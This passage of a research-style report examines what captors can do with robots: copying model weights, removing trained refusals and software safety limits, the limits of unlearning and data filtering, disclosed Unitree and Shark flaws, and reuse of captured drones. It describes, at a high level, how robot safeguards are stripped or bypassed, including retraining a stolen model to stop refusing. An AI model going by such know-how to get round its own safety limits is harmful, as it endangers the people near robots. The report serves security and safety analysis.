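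None of these records mentions AI models or describes an attack on a robot. A robot's maker may have added protections that prevent an attacker from copying the weights. But a single flaw in a Jetson can affect robots from many makers, and a count of flaws like the Robotic Hacking Community's doesn't show this.

### Tesla's Autopilot computer

In 2023, a team from the Technical University of Berlin and an independent researcher gained root access to the computer that runs Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. This is the clearest public case of researchers getting into a commercial machine's driving computer. They had physical access to the computer and used a hardware attack. *Back in the Driver's Seat*, the Chaos Computer Club's summary of their talk that December, reports that they could extract arbitrary code and user data. They also obtained several cryptographic keys, including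 the unique key that the computer uses to identify itself to Tesla's servers.

According to the summary, the computer's security protects Tesla's code and machine-learning models from competitors. An attacker who can read arbitrary code from the system could probably read the models too, but the summary doesn't list neural networks among the things the team took. The key would not have let the team pose as other cars.

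In *Glitching AP4*, another talk about the same work, Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues say their reasons included Autopilot's role in accident investigations and rumours of hidden features. They were not trying to sell Tesla's models, but the protections that keep out competitors also keep third parties away from camera recordings and sensor data that could help explain a crash.

Tesla had not publicly responded when *Voltage Glitching Puts Tesla's "Autopilot" Secrets on Display, Claim Researchers* appeared in early 2024. The article says Tesla was quick to resolve the team's previous exploit, from August 2023, which let owners switch on paid features in the car's entertainment system. Tesla may have changed the Autopilot computer since the article appeared, so the case is better evidence of what a small, skilled team can do with a well-protected machine than of how secure a Tesla is today.

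No one seems to have publicly reported copying a secret VLA from a commercial robot. This may be partly because few robots have carried one for long, and because a captor who succeeded would have little reason to say so. If a robot stores its model unencrypted, or its captor has root access while the model is running, its operator should assume the captor has copied the weights. If the robot has sound encryption and no known flaw, published leakage attacks don't come close to copying a model with billions of weights.

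### What a copy is worth

The obvious buyer is a rival company. *Kraken* puts the cost of training a large neural network at up to tens of millions of dollars. If a copy would save a rival $10 million and each robot costs $250,000, the rival could ruin 39 robots in failed attempts and still come out ahead by succeeding with the fortieth, before laboratory and legal costs.

But the rival saves only the cost of improving the best free model to match the secret one. Nvidia has released its GR00T humanoid models openly, and the start-up Physical Intelligence has done the same with π0.5, a VLA for robot arms. If one of these does most of what the rival needs, the secret model might save it only $500,000, and ruining two robots would cancel that saving. The rival would also have to hide where its model came from.

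A copy may not work in a different body either. Helix controls a humanoid's wrists, torso, head and individual fingers, so its outputs don't match the controls of a wheeled robot with a two-pronged gripper. The maker may also have prepared the model for one particular chip and for control software that the captor would have to copy too. The captor does already have one compatible body, the captured robot.

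Retraining a model for a new robot body is getting easier, which makes a stolen model more useful. Google DeepMind reports that Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 can adapt to a new robot with fewer than 200 examples. Recording 200 examples at five minutes each would take about 17 hours. A captor with the full weights could attempt something similar. They could also retrain the model to stop refusing requests, a danger that *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* raises for any stolen model.

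Some captors might want the weights so they can search in private for weaknesses to exploit in other robots that use the same model. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) shows how much access to the weights can help an attacker. In its test on a real robot arm, the unaltered π0.5 model put a block in a bowl in 14 of 20 attempts. After the researchers changed about a hundred weights selected by their analysis, it failed all 20. Changing the same number of weights at random did no visible harm, and the model succeeded in 16 of 20 attempts.

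The researchers changed the weights in software on a robot they controlled, but an attacker would need a way to alter the weights inside someone else's robot. π0.5 is also an open model, so nobody had to steal it to find its weak points. Keeping a model's weights secret prevents attackers from doing this kind of analysis, but it also prevents outside researchers from doing it and reporting what they find.

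Attackers often don't need the exact model. The survey *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) includes a "transferable" printed-patch attack on self-driving models, meaning that a pattern designed on one model can also fool others. Someone could therefore develop an attack on an open model and try it on a secret one. A copy of the target model would presumably make attacks more reliable, and would let the attacker test them without going near the robot.

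The weights may also reveal information about their training data. The same survey lists a 2026 study of membership inference against VLAs, in which an attacker tries to determine whether a particular recording was in a model's training data. If a maker had trained its model on video from customers' homes, a stolen copy could compromise those customers' privacy even if it were useless to rivals.

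## Can the robot's safety limits be removed?

A captor who controls a robot's main computer can probably remove any safety limit that runs on it, even without a copy of the model weights. Limits in a separate circuit are harder to remove, and new software can't make a motor stronger than its hardware allows.

### From trained refusals to weak motors

Robots can have several safety limits, one behind another. The table starts with the ones closest to the AI model.

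| Limit | What it prevents | Where it runs | Does it depend on a computer the captor may control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Carrying out requests that the model recognises as harmful | In the model's weights, on the robot or in the cloud | Yes, if the model is on the robot |
| Checks on plans and actions | Unsafe steps that the model proposes anyway | A separate program, on the robot or in the cloud | Yes, if the program is on the robot |
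| Geofences and speed caps | Leaving a permitted area or going too fast | Usually the navigation software | Usually |
| Motor-controller limits | Too much current, speed or joint movement | A small processor near the motor | Partly, if the main computer can change the controller's settings |
| Hard-wired protections | Moving after someone presses the emergency stop, or pushing harder than the motor can | Wiring, brakes, gears and motors | No, but the captor can alter the hardware by hand |

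Many robot models rarely refuse commands, so an attacker has little refusal behavior to remove. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers still train vision-language-action models (VLAs) mainly to predict actions or imitate recorded movements. Refusals are more common in the language models that some robots use for conversation and planning.

Chen and colleagues also tested a program that checks actions by having a second AI model assess the scene and the instruction when a task begins, and again about every 20 steps. If the task seemed dangerous, the program made the robot hold still, but it missed hazards that the second model failed to detect. A captor with root access can switch the program off. Moving the check to the cloud helps only if the robot can't move without approval from the cloud, and software on the robot usually enforces that rule, so the captor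 could disable it too.

A geofence is a boundary on a map that the robot's software stops it from crossing. It depends on both the software and the robot's estimate of its position, which usually comes from satellite signals.

A motor controller can reject a dangerous command even when the main computer sends it. This protects against a captor only if the controller also rejects any new limits or software that the maker hasn't signed. Otherwise, a captor who controls the main computer may be able to raise the limits.

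An emergency stop that cuts power to the motors needs no software, but someone has to be close enough to press it, and a captor can disconnect it. Cutting the power can also make a balancing humanoid fall over.

How hard a safety limit is to remove depends on where the maker puts it. A captor can remove a speed limit set in the robot's navigation software by changing one number, but would have to replace the gearbox if the gears limit the speed.

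### The Unitree G1

*The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) gives the most detailed public account of the protections in a commercial humanoid. Mayoral-Vilches, who works for the robot security firm Alias Robotics, took apart a Unitree G1 and studied its files, running software and network traffic. The report withholds the method the firm first used to get into the robot.

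The G1 had more protection than most robots. It encrypted its settings files, changed passwords at every start, and tied part of the encryption to each robot's own hardware. Mayoral-Vilches tried more than 500 times to break that part and failed. The report calls the design probably the most elaborate security architecture in any commercial robot so far, and grades it B+ in one chapter and B in another.

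Another layer of the encryption used the same key in every G1, so breaking that layer on one robot would break it on all of them, although the part tied to the hardware still protected the files. Secure boot appeared limited, and the robot had no attestation. It also ran messaging software that had been unsupported since May 2023.

The bigger problem for safety limits was poor separation between critical and less critical programs. One master program started, stopped and supervised the rest, including those for walking, the arms and hands, the cameras, the voice and software updates. Mayoral-Vilches calls it a single point of failure. Someone who controlled it could access nearly all of the robot's functions. This conclusion is drawn from the architecture and doesn't show that anyone removed a safety limit. The motor controllers might still have rejected some commands. But Laflamme showed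 in 2026 that this level of access to a G1 was possible, by gaining root access from Bluetooth range.

The protections also worked against the robot's owner. The G1 sent status reports to the maker's servers every five minutes without telling the owner, and the encrypted settings made the reports hard to turn off. An owner needs much the same access to stop the reports as a captor needs to remove a speed cap.

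### Ten flaws in a robot dog

*Beyond Model Jailbreak* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports ten flaws in another Unitree robot, the four-legged Go2. Five were in the wireless set-up and network connections, four were in the core software, which included the AI model, the phone app and the cloud accounts, and one was in a physical port.

Only one of the ten concerned the AI model. The Go2 rejected inappropriate requests in English, but answered the same requests in Chinese with insults and unsafe role-play. Huang and colleagues argue that such a gap could cause a robot that takes spoken commands to move dangerously, but they demonstrated the gap only in conversation.

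The Go2's physical port matters most to a captor. The robot didn't enforce secure boot there, so anyone who connected to the port could copy and replace the software without a password. They could then remove any limit that existed only in that software, and the change would survive a restart. A later owner couldn't check whether the software was genuine.

Huang and colleagues recommend locking the port, checking signatures at start-up and during updates, and preventing old versions with known flaws from being reinstalled. They also recommend separate keys for each robot, the same refusals in every language, and a barrier between the conversation software and the motors. They don't report whether Unitree made these changes.

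They conclude that the main risks lie outside the model. The count of nine flaws to one is weak support for this, because they examined many parts of the system around the model but only a narrow part of the model's behaviour. The port is better evidence, because even perfect refusals wouldn't have protected a Go2 whose captor could replace the model along with everything else. But both studies looked at robots from one maker, so they provide little evidence of how well other companies protect theirs.

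### Training that resists retraining

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that someone who holds a model's weights can remove its refusals through further training. Developers who publish their models' weights face this problem with every user, so most research on preventing it concerns downloadable text models rather than robots.

Tamper-resistant training aims to make removing a safeguard nearly as expensive as training a new model. One method, circuit breaking, trains the model to keep its internal signals unchanged on a set of harmless texts and to shift them in an unrelated direction on a set of harmful ones, so that it can't use its knowledge to produce harmful text. A related method, latent adversarial training, disturbs the internal signals to provoke bad behaviour and then trains the model not to produce it.

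These methods don't yet hold up well. Unlearning tries to remove knowledge from a model after training. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the best tamper-resistant versions withstand only several hundred steps of hostile retraining, where a step is one small update to the weights. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that retraining on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken state-of-the-art methods, because they had hidden the knowledge instead of removing it.

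Data filtering leaves dangerous material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-weight language models from scratch. A keyword search flagged about 8 per cent of the documents as possibly related to biological weapons. One version of the filter removed every flagged document. A milder version used a small AI classifier to review the flagged documents in the data for the last part of training and restore those it judged harmless. Filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computing needed for training, and the team saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

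The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) about the missing subject, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training could take. But the original training used 550 billion tokens, about 1,800 times as many. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) warns that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

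Filtering also can't stop a model from using information included in a request. Circuit breaking helped prevent this, but no defence that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood retraining combined with supplied information.

Many robot makers build on a language or vision model that another company has already trained, so they can't filter the data that went into it. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) note in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* that these makers often can't see all of that data either.

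Few developers publish tests of how their models respond to tampering. According to *Open Technical Problems*, OpenAI's gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model whose developer had reported testing it with hostile retraining before release. OpenAI found that the retrained versions stayed below its high-capability thresholds.

### Removing a skill from a robot model

No one seems to have published a test of O'Brien and colleagues' kind of filtering on a robot model. Researchers have tried to remove behaviours from VLAs after training, mostly in simulation.

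Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile*, removed skills by subtraction. They took a model trained on a single skill, such as opening a drawer, and calculated how its weights differed from those it started with:

τ = θ(expert) − θ(base)

They then subtracted this difference from a model that had learned ten skills:

θ(edited) = θ(original) − ατ

Here θ stands for all of a model's weights, and α sets the strength of the edit. Once the expert model exists, the subtraction takes less than a second.

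Removal worked for five of the ten skills. It failed for three others, and removing either of the last two destroyed all the model's other skills. When Wang and colleagues retested the five successes from new starting positions, the simulated robot failed at the removed skill every time, but its other skills kept an average of 52 per cent of their usual success rate, and 4 per cent in the worst case. Removing three or more skills together left the model unable to do anything.

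The team also tested whether retraining would restore one removed skill. After 250 steps, the edited model succeeded in 17 of 20 attempts, while a comparison model that had never learned the skill failed all 20 after the same retraining. Subtraction had apparently masked the skill without erasing it. The result is also some evidence for leaving a skill out of the training data, though it covers only one skill and 250 steps. O'Brien and colleagues tested 10,000 steps on text.

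In *VLA-Forget*, Ranjan and Polyzou (2026) try to remove unwanted behaviour from a vision-language-action (VLA) model by editing its vision component, its language and action layers, and the part that connects them, because the behaviour can be spread across all three. Rounding the model's weights to fit a smaller computer can bring removed behaviour back, and their method reduced this recovery by 55 per cent compared with strong alternatives. They describe the method as approximate and say it doesn't certify that the behaviour has been erased.

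A robot also has to do something sensible instead of the forbidden task. In *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) let an ordinary model begin a forbidden task in simulation, then switched to a model trained not to do it. Some of the retrained models never turned on a stove when they ran from the start, but turned it on in every run when they took over midway. Others stopped but dropped the bottle they were holding.

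Their own method replaces the actions in recordings of the forbidden task with an instruction to hold still and keep the gripper as it is. The model then learns from two kinds of error at once:

L = L(fallback) + L(retain)

The first term measures how far the model's actions are from holding still during the forbidden task, and the second measures how far they are from the recorded actions during permitted tasks. Completion of the forbidden task after a takeover fell from 99.7 to 1.3 per cent, with no drops. Without the second term, the model also stopped doing the permitted tasks. These results are for the model before any captor has tried to retrain it.

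### When the danger is an ordinary movement

Filtering training data worked for biology because the dangerous knowledge appears in recognisable documents. But a robot's dangerous movements are often the same as its useful ones. Handing over a knife takes almost the same motion as handing over a toy, so a robot may still be able to hand over a knife even if every recording of one is removed from its training data.

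In a test close to this, Chen and colleagues built pairs of tasks that need the same movement, one safe and one unsafe, such as placing a power bank on a tray or on a hob. They trained four VLAs only on the safe versions, then compared each model's performance on ten pairs early and late in training. As the models got better at the safe tasks, they also completed more of the unsafe ones. The researchers saw the same pattern on a real robot arm.

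Adding examples of refusal didn't fully solve the problem. Where the safe and unsafe versions looked or sounded alike, the models learned superficial cues instead of recognising the danger.

Wang and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. In sets of tasks that shared movements, attempts to remove one skill usually either failed or badly damaged the others. In one set, the other skills succeeded only 5.8 per cent of the time after the edits. Wang and colleagues caution that they haven't shown that the shared movements were the cause.

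The argument doesn't apply to every dangerous skill. A delivery robot doesn't need to swing a hammer, so its maker can leave that skill out with little loss of usefulness. A captor would then have to teach the robot the skill, though that might take only a couple of hundred recorded demonstrations, about as many as it takes to adapt Google DeepMind's on-device model to a new robot body.

Some physical harm also depends on knowledge, such as which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. Filtering could keep that knowledge from a captor's robot, but the captor could include it in the instruction. An ordinary household robot needs the same knowledge to avoid accidents. Sinha and colleagues use this example to show that a request to clean the kitchen carries unspoken safety expectations. A robot that has never learned about the danger can't meet those expectations.

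Data filtering therefore seems most useful for specialised skills that a robot doesn't need for its job. It offers much less protection in a general household robot, whose owner wants it to pour, carry, cut and switch things on.

### Limits on force, speed and mass

Mechanical limits apply whether or not the robot understands what it is doing. Sinha and colleagues write that hardware limits what any software safety measure can achieve, and they recommend soft materials and mechanically safe designs to reduce the harm when control fails. They give no figures, but the effect of such limits can be estimated from basic physics.

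The energy of a moving robot is ½*mv*², where *m* is its mass and *v* its speed, so halving the speed cuts the energy to a quarter, while halving the mass only cuts it in half. If gears limited a Serve delivery robot to 3 miles per hour, a walking pace, instead of 11, it would hit a pedestrian with about a thirteenth of the energy. But a delivery would take nearly four times as long, and the company would need many more robots to do the same work.

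Limiting force involves a more direct trade-off between safety and usefulness. To lift 20 kilograms, a robot arm must push upwards with about 200 newtons, and it can press against a person about as hard. An arm limited to 20 newtons is much safer but can lift only about 2 kilograms, including the weight of its hand. That may be enough to fold laundry, but not to help someone out of a chair.

Making a robot lighter leaves less room for batteries and makes it tip over more easily when it carries something heavy. Weak motors don't make a heavy humanoid safe, because it can still fall on someone.

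A captor with tools can replace a motor or gearbox if they have suitable parts and the frame and electronics can withstand the extra load. They must repeat this work on every robot, whereas they can copy altered software to other robots of the same design with almost no extra work. Mechanical limits are therefore much less exposed to a class break than software limits.

Limiting a robot's force and speed mainly protects people from being hit or crushed. Many of the hazards that Chen and colleagues tested, such as handing a knife to a baby or putting a power bank on a hob, take very little force. A pavement robot without arms can do few of these things, so a low top speed and a light body remove much of the danger. The maker of a household humanoid with hands still has to rely on software to prevent the hazards that take little force.

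## What can a captured robot be used for, and does it endanger other robots?

Most public evidence of captors reusing robots comes from the war in Ukraine, where both sides recover each other's drones. Many of these drones have a human pilot and little or no AI, so this evidence mainly shows what a captor can do with a robot's hardware.

### Drones that changed sides

Russian troops repair captured Vampires, heavy Ukrainian drones with six rotors that drop bombs and carry supplies, and use them to drop anti-tank mines on Ukrainian positions. They have restored more than 170 since January 2025, about nine a month, according to a Russian military technician quoted in Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Что вообще происходит* (2026). He had every reason to boast, but there is other evidence of the repairs. *Russians are repairing captured Ukrainian Vampire drones* (Levytska, 2026) reports that a Canadian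 analyst found a catalogue of Vampire parts that Russian businesses 3D-print. The analyst thinks Russia repairs Vampires because it has failed to produce its own heavy bomber drones. The repair workshops also work on the drones' software and control links, so either the Vampires had little protection or the workshops found a way around it.

Captors mostly use smaller drones for parts. A Russian officer told the state news agency TASS that one laboratory goes through 1,500 captured drones every two weeks to build 300 to 400 working ones, as Litnarovych reports in *Russia Is Running Low on Drone Parts*. The laboratory salvages motors, circuit boards and other usable parts. The officer also said each new drone takes five or six old ones, which would yield only 250 to 300, so the figures are rough at best.

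A captor can also get around a robot's software protections by replacing its control unit. Volkov and Gorbunov (2026), in *Ценный «Чернозем»*, an article in the Russian newspaper Izvestia, describe a module that replaces a captured drone's control unit within minutes, so nobody has to reprogram the original. If the module works as described, secure boot on the original unit makes no difference, because that unit is no longer in the drone. A manufacturer could design the motor controllers to accept commands only from the control unit they came with. A captor would then have to replace the motor controllers too, but so would a legitimate repairer replacing a broken control unit.

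A captor might also use a recognisable robot to shift the blame for an attack. According to 24 Kanal's *Росія може використовувати захоплені українські дрони для провокацій у Європі* (2026), Russia is probably repairing long-range Ukrainian drones that survived their flights, and could use them for provocations in Europe that look like Ukraine's work. The article is a Ukrainian outlet's forecast and doesn't report an actual attack.

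### Malware for the next user

In the spring of 2025, Russian drone operators complained that some of the captured Ukrainian drones they were reprogramming contained malware. dev.ua's *Russians complained that captured Ukrainian FPV drones contain computer viruses* traces the complaint to a Telegram channel run by a project that trains Russian pilots. According to the channel, some of the malware damaged the USB port of any computer connected to the drone, and some blocked the drone from being reprogrammed. The channel said the most dangerous kind stayed hidden until the drone flew again, then revealed the new pilot's location or let Ukraine take over the controls.

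There is less evidence than the number of articles suggests. A Euromaidan Press article summarises an analysis by the Forbes contributor Vikram Mittal, which relied on a social media video and a Reddit post about it. *Ukraine's Trojan Horse Drones* (McNabb, 2025) presents the three kinds of malware as established fact and cites Forbes. These accounts all seem to go back to the Russian complaints. The pilots' trainers may have exaggerated a rare problem, and Ukraine would benefit from the story even if it were false, because Russian technicians would still have to check every drone.

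Malware that blocks reprogramming serves much the same purpose as a tamper response that wipes the keys. Both can fail if the captor only wants the motors or replaces the infected chip. Commercial makers would also struggle to copy the more aggressive versions, because software that wrecks a thief's computer would also wreck a repair shop's.

### What examiners learned from wrecked drones

Ukraine's Defence Intelligence agency has found the same small AI computer, Nvidia's Jetson Orin, in several Russian weapons. In June 2025 it reported one in the V2U, a strike drone that it said could search for and choose targets by itself (Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). Later that month it reported another in a Shahed-136 attack drone shot down over the Sumy region, which could compare images from its infrared camera with models stored on board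 (Khrystoforov, 2025, *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone*). In August 2026 the agency found a Jetson Orin in a cruise missile, with markings that dated it to March 2025, after the West had imposed broad export restrictions on Russia.

The most informative wreck came from an attack on Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, in which a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station and killed three people. The New York Times reported in August that the drone had apparently chosen its final target without a human operator. According to Meduza's summary of that article, *NYT* (2026), the drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator, and none of the group of about six was transmitting radio signals.

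Ukrainian officials told the newspaper that the Jetson in the drone wasn't encrypted. Examiners could therefore see the terrain images the drone could use to stay on course, and code showing what kinds of objects its developers had trained it to attack, reportedly including propane tanks. The reports don't mention copying the weights, but examiners could presumably have done so if the weights were also stored unencrypted.

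Outsiders have confirmed only part of this. The newspaper's reporters photographed Jetson computer modules inside two other drones, and Nvidia identified them from the photographs, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). The account of the software comes from Ukrainian officials and experts. Nvidia denied selling the modules in Russia but said it couldn't track those that resellers pass on. The module costs only a few hundred dollars.

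Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026) dates the Molniya tests to between May and July 2026, so Ukraine could study the system while it was still experimental. Knowing what a drone looks for can help the other side decide which sites to protect. Russia may have expected the explosions to destroy the computers, but some of the drones failed to detonate and stayed largely intact.

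The Hornet is a US-made AI strike drone that Ukraine uses against supply routes. Russian forces took apart a captured one and reverse-engineered its hardware but didn't get the software that makes it effective, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia captures Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics*. The article doesn't explain what protected the software. Russia would also have little reason to announce that it had copied the software, so the report is weak evidence that the protection worked.

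Examiners can learn a lot from a captured robot without reading its software. Laichter (2026), in *Inside the institution where Ukraine races to counter Russia's evolving drones*, describes researchers in Kyiv with a device from a Russian Geran drone that measures the Earth's magnetic field for navigation. From the device, they learned that Russia was working on another way for drones to navigate, which is useful for Ukraine to know because Ukraine jams satellite signals.

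### The Cologne case

On the night of 10 October 2026, a humanoid robot in Cologne touched a 16-year-old girl's buttocks and made thrusting movements towards her, according to police. Police opened an investigation into possible sexual harassment. The suspects were the robot's presumed owner, also 16, and a 19-year-old companion. ABC News' *Police confiscate robot that groped 16-year-old girl* (2026), an Associated Press report, says the two allegedly filmed the incident and streamed it online with commentary. Neither faced charges as of 13 October.

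Police found the robot in the boot of a car and seized it along with the suspects' phones. A spokesman called the case "new territory for us." Police were still investigating whether someone had programmed the robot's movements in advance or controlled it live.

Nothing in the report suggests that anyone had tampered with the robot. It was about 120 centimetres tall and only had to walk up to someone and move its body to cause the incident, both of which are ordinary functions of a humanoid. Secure boot and encrypted storage could have worked perfectly without preventing the incident. A lower limit on force would probably not have helped either, because the harm didn't depend on the robot's strength.

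A maker could forbid its robots to touch people, but that would rule out many kinds of care work. A rule allowing only welcome contact would be hard to write, because a camera can't reliably tell who has agreed to be touched. Videos from the same night show the robot hugging other women while bystanders laugh. A log of the robot's commands, if it keeps one, might be more useful, because it could help show who was controlling the robot and whether they did so live. The law can then deal with the people responsible, as it would if they had used a remote-controlled toy.

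### Owners who fix robots and researchers who inspect them

Some captors have good reasons for getting past a maker's protections. If a company goes bankrupt and shuts down the servers its robots depend on, an owner who wants to keep using one may need to install software that the company never signed. Secure boot would block the owner just as it blocks a thief, and nobody would be left to give permission.

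Privacy is another reason to hack a robot. Mayoral-Vilches, who documented the Unitree G1's undisclosed reports to its maker, advises people with Unitree robots to use an isolated Wi-Fi network and turn off Bluetooth. "You need to hack the robot to secure it for real," he says in IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025).

Outside researchers also find flaws that a maker has missed or ignored. Mayoral-Vilches says these researchers focus on Unitree mainly because its robots are affordable and easy to get. The long list of known flaws in Unitree robots may therefore partly reflect how many people have looked. Robots that outsiders can't buy could have just as many flaws that nobody has reported.

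An owner can end up doing this kind of research by accident. When Azdoufal tried to steer his DJI vacuum, the company's servers gave him an owner's access to nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries, according to Fortune (2026). He could have watched live video, switched on microphones and drawn floor plans of strangers' homes. Instead, he reported the flaw to the technology site The Verge. A ban on all tampering would have made him less likely to discover the flaw, but someone less honest could still have found it.

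### One vacuum's certificate

Azdoufal's vacuum gave him access to other people's vacuums because of a mistake on the company's servers. A flaw in Shark's robot vacuums had a similar cause, but to exploit it, an attacker first had to extract a secret from a vacuum they had.

Each Shark vacuum identified itself to the company's cloud service with its own digital certificate. A researcher known as tokay0 found that the certificate from one vacuum could also be used to send commands to other vacuums in the same cloud region. On models with the necessary hardware, an attacker could get the live camera feed, the stored map of the home and the Wi-Fi password.

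The flaw could have affected many vacuums. Over 24 hours, tokay0 saw more than 1.5 million serial numbers in one region, and about 674,000 of them returned the type of reply linked to the command feature. Modern Robotics & A.I. stresses that this doesn't mean anyone hacked 674,000 vacuums, and there is no public evidence that criminals used the flaw.

The case also shows that giving every robot its own key isn't enough to protect the others. In IoT M2M Council's *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum*, the security tester Edwin Shuttleworth describes the flaw as a failure to separate authentication from authorisation. Authentication establishes which device is connecting, and authorisation determines what that device may do. Shark's cloud correctly identified the vacuum but then let it send commands to other vacuums.

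SharkNinja, the maker, made a fix on 20 July 2026 that didn't require owners to install anything. The fix seems to have come only after publicity. CyberInsider reports that the usual 90-day period for keeping a flaw private had already expired, and Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands* originally had a headline that called the flaw unpatched. The company told Tom's Hardware on 21 July that it had "completely addressed" the problem.

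### Two flaws in Unitree robots

Two sets of flaws in Unitree's robots show how a secret can endanger a fleet in different ways.

Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed the earlier set, called UniPwn, on 20 September 2025. It affected the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids. Unitree had built fixed encryption keys into the robots' software, so someone who learned those keys could gain root access to any affected robot within Bluetooth range. The attack was "wormable", meaning one compromised robot could automatically attack others nearby. The researchers published only a demonstration that restarted a robot.

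They had first contacted Unitree in May and went public after the company stopped replying in July. On 29 September, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would send them to customers soon. Makris was especially worried about a Go2 that police in Nottinghamshire, England, were testing. He said the force ignored his attempt to warn it before publishing.

In the later case, UniBLEed, each robot had its own secret, but Unitree's cloud did not restrict access to the robot's owner. Laflamme, who disclosed the flaws on 27 August 2026, found that anyone with a valid Unitree account could obtain the key material for someone else's G1 EDU, the research version of the humanoid. With that key and another flaw, an attacker in Bluetooth range could gain root access. Laflamme also described this attack as wormable, but he tested its spread on only two robots in one room.

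Unitree added the ownership check in July. An attacker then needed either an account linked to that robot or a key they already had, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026). This greatly reduced the danger to the fleet, but did less to stop a captor who is also the registered owner. Laflamme hasn't checked version 1.5.5.0 of the robot software, released on 1 September.

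Physical capture wasn't necessary for either attack, although having a robot to take apart makes such flaws easier to find.

### When does attacking a fleet pay?

An attacker who wants to take over many robots has two kinds of cost. Finding the flaw and building the attack costs an amount *C*, which the attacker pays once. Each robot then costs a further amount *c*, for example for travel, equipment or time. If each robot is worth *v* to the attacker, an attack on *n* robots pays when

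*nv* > *C* + *nc*

If *v* is larger than *c*, this is the same as

*n* > *C* / (*v* − *c*)

If *v* is smaller than *c*, the attacker loses money on every robot, and a larger fleet only makes the loss worse.

Suppose the one-time cost is $200,000 and each robot is worth $50 to the attacker, perhaps for the data it holds. The table uses these invented figures to compare three ways of protecting a fleet of 10,000 robots.

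| How the maker handles keys | Cost per robot (*c*) | Robots needed for a profit | Result for 10,000 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| All robots share one key | $5 | 4,445 | $250,000 profit |
| Each robot has its own key, which an attacker can get remotely with some work | $40 | 20,001 | $100,000 loss |
| Each robot has its own key, and an attacker has to open the robot to get it | $2,000 | No number is enough | $19.7 million loss |

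Separate keys raise *c* only if the rest of the system enforces the separation. Shark's vacuums had separate certificates and the G1 EDU had separate keys, but in both cases a mistake in the cloud lowered *c* again by making other robots easier to reach. The maker of such a fleet could spend a lot on tamper-resistant chips and gain very little until it fixed its servers.

A faster fix also limits *n*. If an attacker with the shared key can reach 500 robots a day, the attack takes nine days to become profitable. A maker that notices within a week and closes the hole in its cloud will leave the attacker with a loss. A fix that each owner has to install takes longer to reach the whole fleet.

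A robot's value also depends on the attacker. If each robot were worth $3,000 to the attacker instead of $50, opening them one at a time would become profitable after 200, even if each cost $2,000 to open. An army might spend far more than $2,000 per robot to disable an enemy's robots, since it isn't trying to make money.

Giving each robot its own keys can help stop a captor from using one robot to control the others, but it does much less to protect the model's weights. If every robot carries the same model, a captor needs to copy it from only one of them. The theft is profitable when the model is worth more than *C* + *c*, however many robots the maker has sold.

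### Robots that know only part of the mission

A captured robot can also reveal what the rest of its group is doing. This is a particular problem for swarms, groups of robots that cooperate without a central controller. If every member carries the full plan, capturing one reveals the plan for all of them.

In *Secure and secret cooperation in robot swarms* (2021), Castelló Ferrer and colleagues proposed a way to limit this by storing the mission in a Merkle tree, a structure built from cryptographic fingerprints. A fingerprint is a short number that is easy to compute from a piece of data but very hard to turn back into that data.

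To build the tree, the operator computes a fingerprint for each instruction, then combines the fingerprints in pairs and computes a new fingerprint for each pair. This continues until there is only one left, called the root. For four instructions with fingerprints *h*₁ to *h*₄, the root is

*R* = *H*(*H*(*h*₁, *h*₂), *H*(*h*₃, *h*₄))

where *H* is the function that computes fingerprints. Changing any instruction changes the root.

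The robots carry the fingerprints but not the instructions. A robot combines what it senses with an action it could take, computes the fingerprint of the combination, and carries out the action if the fingerprint matches that of the next step. It can then prove to the others that the step belongs to the mission by sending them the step and a few fingerprints from the tree, which they use to recompute the root. For a mission with *n* instructions, the proof needs about log₂ *n* fingerprints, so 1,024 instructions require only ten.

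The team tested the method on two tasks: foraging, in which robots collect objects, and forming a maze with their bodies. In both, the robots completed the steps in the right order without explicit knowledge of the overall goal. *Secure Encoded Instruction Graphs for End-to-End Data Validation in Autonomous Robots* (Peña Queralta et al., 2020) extended the idea to individual robots and to robots that work with people. In its proof of concept, encoding the full mission had minimal impact on the robot's behavior.

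A captor could still learn any steps that the robot had already worked out, and fingerprints hide the remaining steps only if those steps are hard to guess. A captor could guess whether the robot was meant to turn left or right, but might not be able to guess which of a million possible objects it was meant to find. The method would also be harder to use when an operator can't write the mission as a list of exact steps, as when a household robot has to interpret a request to tidy the kitchen.

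A captor might also send the robot back to mislead the others. The proofs make it harder to pass off an invented instruction as part of the mission, but a robot could still report false observations. A swarm therefore needs a way to decide which robots it will work with. *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (2026) addresses this problem for swarms that new members can join.

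## What has tampering with cash machines and cars shown?

Criminals have tampered with cash machines and cars for decades, and police and insurers have recorded the losses. Both machines are valuable, stand in public overnight and attract professional thieves. Makers changed their designs during that time, so the records provide a natural experiment in which researchers can compare theft with and without a given protection.

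### A safe with a computer on top

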